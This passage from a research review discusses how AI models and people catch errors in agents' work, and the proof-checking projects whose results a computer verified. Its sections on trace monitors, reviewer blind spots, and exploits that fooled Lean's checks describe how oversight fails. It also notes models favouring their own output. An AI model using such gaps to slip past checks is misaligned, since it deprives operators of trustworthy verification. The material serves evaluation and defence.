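Models do much worse when they have to find several errors of different kinds. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared ten ways of reviewing 30 Korean-language code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and with five errors planted in each. On average, a review found 20% to 40% of the planted errors, and only 21% to 35% of its findings matched a planted error. GPT-5.4, given the original request, found 38% of the planted errors, with about five unmatched findings for every two that matched.

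Some of the unmatched findings may have been real errors that nobody planted, and Song did not check the matching software by hand. The reviewers' severity ratings did little to distinguish planted errors from unmatched findings. Reviewers from other developers rated 70% of the planted errors they found as major or critical, but also 55% of their unmatched findings.

The task probably explains most of the difference between the two studies, although Song's models were also older. Farrag's reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about a small program, while Song's had to decide what to look for, and some had no copy of the original request. Reviewing a customer notice or a revenue forecast is more like Song's task, so an operator shouldn't expect a 99% catch rate there.

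### Whether two models make the same mistakes

An operator who adds a second reviewer needs to know how much wrong work both will accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the two reviewers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of wrong work, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

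p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors are independent. The second is the extra overlap from errors that tend to occur together.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether simple claims were true. They read the judgements both from the models' answers and from probes, small programs that estimate a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

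The formula shows why adding a reviewer from a different model family may help so little. Suppose two reviewers each accept 30% of wrong price changes. If the correlation is 0.36, both accept 16.6% of them, and if it is 0.26, both accept 14.5%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each reviewer accepts only 20% of wrong changes, both accept 9.8%. A more accurate second reviewer can therefore help more than one from a different developer.

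Other experiments also found that using models from different developers does not reliably lead to different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage of checking helped most when its errors differed most from those of the first stage, although the experiment tested only six arrangements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a model built for judging. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that the judging model made with confidence.

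Two reviews can also differ simply because a model's output varies from run to run. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Opus reviewed the same code change, and each found problems the other missed. The study warns against attributing the different findings to model family, because it did not measure how much two reviews by the same model would differ.

Song found that two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 43% and two by GPT-5.4 found 52%. The difference between the mixed pair and the two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance, so the mixed pair may have beaten the two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer.

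In Song's experiment, hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewer made little difference. Claude's F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct, was 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced it. That difference could be due to chance. The fresh session also lacked the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning. A second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%. A fresh session is still a sensible default because it takes little extra effort.

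There is more reason for caution when a model chooses between its own work and someone else's, because models in Hong's tests at Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes an experiment that would give operators clearer guidance. Researchers would plant known errors in realistic pull requests and compare reviews by the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

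Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The operator separately asks each reviewer two opposite questions, such as whether the notice and the billing file have the same date and whether they have different dates. A reviewer that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. In the experiments, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their answers, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't expose a reviewer whose answers to the two questions are consistent but wrong.

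### Reading a trace for signs of trouble

A reviewer who reads the trace has far more material, and much of what looks irregular in it is harmless. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) built fifteen detectors for CUGA, an IBM system in which several agents divide up a task. Some detectors check the format of a step's input or output. Others look for information that changed between stages, or for actions that don't match the model's stated reasoning.

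Mulian and colleagues applied the detectors to traces from 24 tasks. They reported detection rates of 64% to 88%, which they attributed to the detectors' sensitivity to any departure from instructions. Many of these departures were minor, and the agents often recovered from them. The rates measure how often the detectors raised an alarm, not how often the alarms were correct. The alarms may help a developer improve the system, but they are too frequent to be much help to an operator deciding whether to accept a particular job.

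Simple format checks are still worthwhile. According to Mulian and colleagues, problems reading a model's output caused nearly 38% of task failures in deployed systems. In one CUGA trace, the data contained a field called "applications" where the instructions required "available_apps". A program can catch this kind of mismatch at a handoff without using a model to judge it.

Recognising which kind of failure occurred is harder. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) had models read 393 traces and decide which of 13 failure types from the MAST list each one contained. Averaged across the types, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25% of the failures, and 31% of its reports were right. Random flags would have been right about as often, because 30.5% of the correct answers were "yes". A program that always answered "no" would have been right 69.5% of the time, more often than any model in the main results.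 Newer models may do much better, but operators have reason to be wary of a trace monitor backed only by an overall accuracy figure.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark whose task is closer to what operators need. A monitor must read a long trace, look for important choices that the agent made without telling the user, and point to the evidence. In the price change, a good monitor would find the step where the agent assumed that £24 included tax, and the operator could then settle the question by reading a few lines.

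### Finding the step that caused the failure

When a test invoice shows the wrong amount, the operator needs to know where the mistake began. The agent might misread the start date at step 3, copy it into the billing file at step 12 and discover the wrong invoice at step 40. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error causes the failure, which here is step 3. Step accuracy measures how often a method finds that step. Agent accuracy measures how often it names the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps.

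Two datasets from 2025 made it possible to compare methods for finding errors in agents' runs. Who&When, by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether a method can identify the responsible agent and the decisive step in a failed run. TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues, records the type and location of several errors in each trace. Mulian and colleagues report that even strong models reached only about 11% accuracy on TRAIL.

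EDGE tries to improve on this by using how one error leads to another. Hou and colleagues first looked for pairs of error types in which one usually came before the other, and the second was more likely when the first had occurred. To test whether the first caused the second, they had a model repair the first error in a recorded trace. They then continued the run from there with the tool results unchanged, and another model judged whether the second error had disappeared. In TRAIL, for example, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context.

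The resulting map guides a reviewer in two passes. The reviewer first lists the errors it can see in a trace, then looks for likely consequences of those errors that it hasn't listed. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on TRAIL, which covers general assistant tasks and software tasks.

| What the model had to identify | General tasks, without EDGE | General tasks, with EDGE | Software tasks, without EDGE | Software tasks, with EDGE |
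|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error (F1) | 33.5% | 42.1% | 26.7% | 39.0% |
| Location | 35.7% | 30.2% | 6.4% | 16.6% |
| Type and location together | 13.7% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

EDGE was much better at suggesting what had gone wrong than where it had happened. On general tasks, it raised Gemini's catch rate for planning and coordination errors from 26.5% to 50.8%. These errors often follow from earlier ones, so a map of causes gives the reviewer a reason to look for them. Gemini caught fewer errors in running the system itself, which tend to come first.

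Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, did worse with EDGE at identifying error types on general tasks. Hou and colleagues also built the map from the same traces they used for the main test. When they rebuilt it from 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest, two models still improved on TRAIL, by 8.4 and 2.4 points.

Other methods also use the connections between steps. *DeFA* (2026) looks for events that may have broken the task's requirements, then traces where they came from and what they affected. It found the exact decisive step on Who&When 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points more often than earlier methods. *CoLFA* (2026) uses handoffs to choose which steps to examine together. In the price change example, it would examine the step that read the date together with the step that used it, even if thirty unrelated tool calls came between them.

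Comparing a failed run with a successful one can also help explain the failure. Mulian and colleagues did this for 26 pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair used different models on the same task. The comparison gave a better explanation than the failed trace alone in 12 pairs and was never worse. In one case, a tool that read only the failed trace reported that the planning agent had produced no output. The comparison showed that the agent had looked for product reviews when the task was to find answers to a customer's question.

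This was a small test, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves. An operator can still try the method cheaply by running the task again with another model in a copy of the firm's systems. Even when the comparison doesn't identify the exact cause, it should show where the two runs began to differ, so a person has much less of the trace to read.

### People checking an agent's code

People often miss errors even when they know that an agent's tests are incomplete. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a planted defect. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects (39%).

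Most participants who missed a defect had tried to find one. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the supplied tests, but in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They failed to recognise it in five of these and failed to fix the defect in another four.

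In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a member's running balance, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the bug, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. The participant had to think of the particular way the code might be wrong.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed or failed to fix one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Advanced programmers (only seven people) fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners (only six) fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

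Participants' success also varied greatly by task, from 8% to 75%, so the 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

People can also miss errors when they review a short check instead of the whole program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 programmers on AI-written postconditions for short functions. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct postconditions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both judgements.

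Some of the errors were easy to overlook. One function had to report whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given limit. An AI-written postcondition for it excluded pairs of equal numbers, when it should only have avoided comparing an entry with itself, so it would reject a correct answer for a list with the same number twice.

At these rates, a programmer's approval added little information. It multiplies the odds that a postcondition is right by 0.74/0.51, or about 1.45. If a postcondition were 78% likely to be right before review, one programmer's approval would raise that only to about 84%. Someone who relies on AI-written postconditions should therefore read them and also run them on examples of correct and incorrect work, including some planted errors.

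Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests. Both habits save time, but neither would catch a price change that followed a sensible plan but used the wrong start date.

### Whether traces, summaries and explanations help people

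More information about an agent's work does not always help people find its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, participants had the full trace with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. Many found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

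The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

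The list of requirements and assumptions did best but took longest. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the result. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may explain why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps without drawing attention to errors in them.

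In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole improvement came from two fewer false alarms. Participants who found an error took 3.8 minutes on average to find it, down from 4.5.

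When people accepted a wrong answer, the new display also raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven. The researchers thought the green ticks might be partly responsible. A tick appeared beside any requirement the trace listed as met, even when the trace was wrong. For the price change, a tick should appear only when a program has checked the relevant file or record.

Written explanations also had mixed effects. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, explanations did not improve programmers' judgement overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, but average confidence was still higher with a poor explanation (4.25 out of five) than with none (3.99).

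An AI critique is more useful if a person can test it without trusting the model. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor. It showed that, given 35 and 21, the program would keep repeating the same calculation. A reviewer could run the program on those numbers and watch it fail. According to model judges, 99.5% of such explanations for correct rejections identified the planted bug, but Farrag did not test whether the explanations helped people decide.

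### Reducing over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's work with less checking than its risks justify. Feedback on missed errors may reduce it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks tested something relevant, and they interpreted the checks' results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

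A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous task had failed its tests. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed one of 11. That second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

These results suggest that an operator should occasionally plant an error in the work that staff review and tell them soon afterwards whether they caught it. This would give staff practice and let the operator estimate how often they catch errors. The operator would need to plant the errors in copies of the work so that none could reach customers.

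People can also judge work by who they think produced it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 students and professionals chose between pairs of security fixes. AI models had written every fix, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of the two. Some participants then switched to the supposedly human fix, although most ignored the label. Hiding the author's identity is an easy precaution when a reviewer has to choose between two versions.

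When a firm's agents produce hundreds of small changes a day, reviewers can't spend ten minutes on each one. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher. That is reasonable as long as someone decides in advance which work is high-stakes. Convincing results and passed tests are a poor basis for that decision, because work with hidden defects can look convincing and pass its tests.

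### Models and people on coordination failures

Song planted contradictions between parts of a document or program. The results are the closest evidence on how well models catch coordination failures. The table gives the average catch rate for each type of error.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% |
| Internal inconsistency | 37% | 53% |
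| Poor recovery from a failure | 19% | 34% |
| Circumstances not handled | 13% | 26% |
| Missing function | 19% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 also had the original request, which may have helped. Even so, it found only about half the inconsistencies when both conflicting parts were in the same piece of work. It had more trouble finding missing functions, probably because a reviewer has no text to notice. An agent that forgets one of the five price edits makes the same kind of omission.

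People also miss mismatches between an agent's record and the actual result. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked for two side dishes to be added to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant could have caught the error by opening the cart, but not by reading the trace more carefully.

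None of these experiments tested people and models on the same set of coordination failures, so their catch rates don't show which reviewer is better. Gorbett and colleagues used single claims. The studies by Farrag, by Kaufman and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues used short programs or functions. Song used one document or module at a time, while the later studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used long traces that ended in a single answer. TRAIL covers errors across many steps, but finding an error in a trace is a different task from comparing the database, billing file and email that exist after a run.

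When work is spread across several systems, the operator can make the reviewer's task more like Farrag's. The operator can supply the reference record and all five places, then ask whether each has the right price, date and group of customers, rather than whether the price change looks right. An ordinary program should compare the exact values, because it won't miss a date. A model can judge whether the wording of the notice excludes annual subscribers, and a second model can look for important facts that the questions don't cover.

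Human reviewers are most useful when a request leaves a choice open. When an aquarium charged different prices on different days, three participants noticed that the agent had picked one without asking. Some families would want the average price, and others the highest or the weekend price. A reviewer could find the price the agent used in the trace, but would need the family to say when it planned to visit.

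## Reports from large projects judged by proofs or test suites

In 2026, AI companies reported several huge projects in which a program checked the result. Most used a proof checker, and one used a suite of ordinary tests. Reviewers miss errors even in short documents, so no reviewer could vouch for 13 million lines of code that AI agents wrote in 11 days. But we have good reason to trust one body of work of that size, because it is a mathematical proof and a computer checked every step.

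### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, a common language for machine-checked proofs, treats a mathematical statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the object has the type its author claims. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so the result doesn't depend on how the author found it or on whether the author was careless or dishonest.

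Every proof depends on axioms, statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Authors can add others, or leave a gap by writing `sorry`, which Lean records as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes several levels of checking. Blue ticks beside a theorem mean that Lean's kernel accepted its proof, given everything the file imports. Listing the theorem's axioms reveals any gap or added assumption in the results it relies on. The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. Someone the operator trusts writes the statement in a reference file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, that it uses only permitted axioms and that the chosen kernels accept it. The guide recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

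Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why Lean's blue ticks alone aren't enough. The security firm found a text-cutting function that could give different results for the same input. By Lean's definition the result was empty, but the compiled version of the function returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. The firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the blue ticks appeared. Listing the proof's axioms revealed an extra one that made Lean accept the compiled code's results.

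The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that exploited a kernel bug. In the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix one hour after the report. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious proof could exploit the bug even when the operator used comparator. A separately written kernel, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. A second kernel therefore protects better against accidents than against a proof designed to exploit bugs in both.

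### Whether the statement means what people intended

A proof checker can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, so people would eventually notice the mistake.

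A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI model had to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model made x a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false claim became provable. The firm in the price example could make a similar mistake by proving that its billing program charges the right amount to every customer whose plan is both monthly and annual. No such customers exist, so the theorem would be true even if the program charged everyone 24p.

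These mistakes are common when AI models write the statements. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

With software, a proof may also describe the wrong program. If a model reads the billing program and writes a simplified version in Lean, any proof applies only to the simplified version. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database, and got essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. They recommend translating the code mechanically where possible. A partial check that takes less work is to run the program and the formal version on the same inputs and compare the results.

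People can limit how much they have to read by deciding in advance which statements matter. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) describes a platform where people check the main theorem, the definitions it depends on and a few milestones, while agents freely add smaller results in between. To help people who don't know Lean, a separate agent translates each important statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original wording. A person then compares the translation with the original.

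### The first Fermat proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long. A group at Imperial College London has funding from 2024 to 2029 to write a proof in Lean, but doesn't expect to finish every part by then.

The Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng set Claude agents the same task. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed because the agents "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped collaborating effectively. Peng then moved the work to Prove2Me, which his group at Columbia University had developed. Dozens of agents, using a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, finished the proof in 11 days in August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September. People wrote only the one-line goal and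 occasional comments on priorities, such as a request for one major theorem soon.

Prove2Me changed how the agents divided the work. When agents share a set of files, their edits conflict, and one change can force the computer to recompile everything that depends on it. On Prove2Me, each statement is a separate object that nobody can edit after submission, and its proof is in a separate file. A proof can use statements that nobody has proved yet. If an agent shows that the final theorem follows from statements A and B, other agents can work on A and B without opening the final theorem's file. Once they have proved both, the platform marks the final theorem proved too.

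These links form a graph showing which statements still need proofs. An agent that has forgotten earlier work or has just joined can use the graph to choose a useful task. Agents also write a plain-language description of every statement so that others can find and reuse it.

The agents still wrote false statements. Lean would never accept a proof of one, but agents could waste days trying to prove it or building other proofs on it, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives several examples. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., and by 12:54 the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the last day, one reviewer relied on an argument about a particular case and approved a false statement. A second agent calculated the case and found a counterexample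 before anyone had used the statement in a proof.

### Why "Proved" was not the final check

At 10 p.m. on 17 August, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. A team member asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised, and an agent replied that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This was a more careful final report than many agents give.

The agent had good reason for the caveat, because Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, against only the statements that proof relied on, and had never compiled them all together. In principle, two statements might each have been proved using the other, or a proof might have used a slightly different statement from the one in the graph.

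The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the day after that it built them as one Lean project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had relied on a gap or on any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator then confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the entire proof. The project also derived the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so an odd intermediate definition could not have weakened the final result.

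People outside Anthropic need a powerful computer to repeat these checks. Xena describes running out of memory when first trying to compile the code, and declining to make any claim about it until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The proof is correct, but it would be hard to maintain. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic result appears in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib required individual repairs to 19% of the proof files. The project proves several famous theorems only in the restricted forms it needed, so a mathematician can't cite it for the general results.

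### The second Fermat proof

In November, Martin described a repeat with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. They had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing them.

Anthropic gave them the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, and 47 proved results from the first project. Much of the hard work of dividing up the proof was therefore already done.

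One agent led the other 999. Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch in Git, a system that tracks changes to shared code. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, and submitted their proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them. They had separate machines because earlier, when about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart when memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

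The table separates the devices that prevented coordination failures from those that detected errors after agents had made them.

| Device | Project | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statements nobody could edit | First | Prevented agents from changing a statement that other proofs relied on |
| A separate file for each proof | First | Prevented conflicting edits |
| Graph of unfinished statements | First | Helped prevent agents from losing track of the work |
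| Database of claimed tasks | Second | Helped prevent duplicated work |
| Separate machines and branches | Second | Prevented agents from overwriting each other's unfinished files |
| Agents reviewing statements | First | Detected false statements |
| Lean's check of each proof | Both | Detected invalid steps |
| Recompiling everything together | First | Could detect parts that did not fit |

The failed early attempts also used Lean, which gave the agents an excellent way to detect bad proofs, but they still lost track of what they were doing. Preventing this had a drawback, because agents working in separate files often proved the same small results again.

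### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math, an AI company, worked on a much longer proof, that of the classification theorem for finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines.

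The work exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom listed 34 differences from the published record as noteworthy. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used another route. To formalize the proof in Lean, they had to settle points that human readers had passed over for decades.

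This theorem's statement is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena estimates that its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof existed.

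That evidence is stronger against some mistakes than others. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, so Lean could not have accepted a proof. If an overly broad definition let in extra groups, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true.

### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs can also cover ordinary software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take years. Anthropic says experts spent 20 person-years on a well-known proof about seL4, the core of an operating system.

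Smith (2026) explains in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests whether programs crash by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that software converted the existing tests into formal specifications, and that Claude then proved the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs were in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

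The proofs rule out memory errors, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it, in single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V processors. This is a narrower result than "123 libraries are secure", and another program might call a library in a way that the tests never do. The proofs also don't generally show that a library gives the right answers. An equivalent proof for the firm's billing program would show that it never crashes, but wouldn't detect a fault that charged every customer £24 a month early.

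Within that scope, the proofs are very strong. They apply to the compiled code the processor runs, rather than a simplified version of it, and cover every input up to the size limit. OpenNET reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs the existing tests had missed, and Claude had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them. In a separate case, Claude proved that a compression program in Linux follows its published standard, which is much closer to proving that the program does its job.

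### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. None of the three had Lean code.

According to Xena, the code that accompanies a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result, so the papers with code aren't necessarily all correct. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and some of the code was apparently unfinished when the company released the papers.

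As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the Lean statements with the written ones, compiled the code and checked the axioms for many of the other papers. Xena saw no reason to expect these checks to fail. Until someone does them, knowing that a paper "comes with Lean code" gives a reader less assurance than the Fermat proof does, even though both proofs rely on the same kernel.

### A C compiler built against tests

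Most software has no formal specification, so its developers rely on tests. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a large project that relied on them in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). Sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. They worked without internet access in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

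There was no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two chose the same task, Git made the second choose another. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added an automatic check that blocked changes that broke existing code.

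The earlier tests were independent, so each agent could work on a different failure, but compiling the Linux kernel was one huge test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler, so different agents could find and fix different bugs. They also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which no test of a single file could reveal.

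The compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most standard suites, but it had serious gaps. It relied on GCC for the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiler output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. The tests mainly checked whether compiled programs worked, so they gave the agents little reason to make those programs fast.

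### What these reports cannot show

Companies choose which projects to publish and seldom say how many others failed. OpenAI's release is a partial exception: Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the papers contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. Anthropic acknowledges failed attempts at the Fermat proof but doesn't say how many. An operator can't use any of these projects to estimate how often a similar one would succeed.

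None of these projects had a comparison group either. The second Fermat team was much faster than the first, but it had a newer model, far more agents, different tools and a head start, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with Prove2Me. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions used it to write 151,000 lines of Lean from a textbook, while an earlier project by other researchers used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines from a different textbook. The Prove2Me project also had stronger models. To measure the platform's effect, researchers would have to change only the platform and not the model, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

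The tasks were also unusually easy to specify. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and C has a published standard, large test suites and an existing compiler to compare with. The agents that built text-based games for Anthropic had no comparable definition of a good game. Most office work is closer to the games. It also tends to have consequences outside the computer, whereas an agent can try again if Lean rejects its proof.

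## Agents in use: surveys, records and incidents

Few operators have a proof checker or a complete test suite for the work they delegate to agents. The evidence on what they do instead comes from surveys, software logs of agents' work, and published accounts of failures. Nearly all of it concerns programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for almost half of a sample of nearly a million tool calls, and that no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

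### What practitioners say about their checks

LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for a November 2026 report. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

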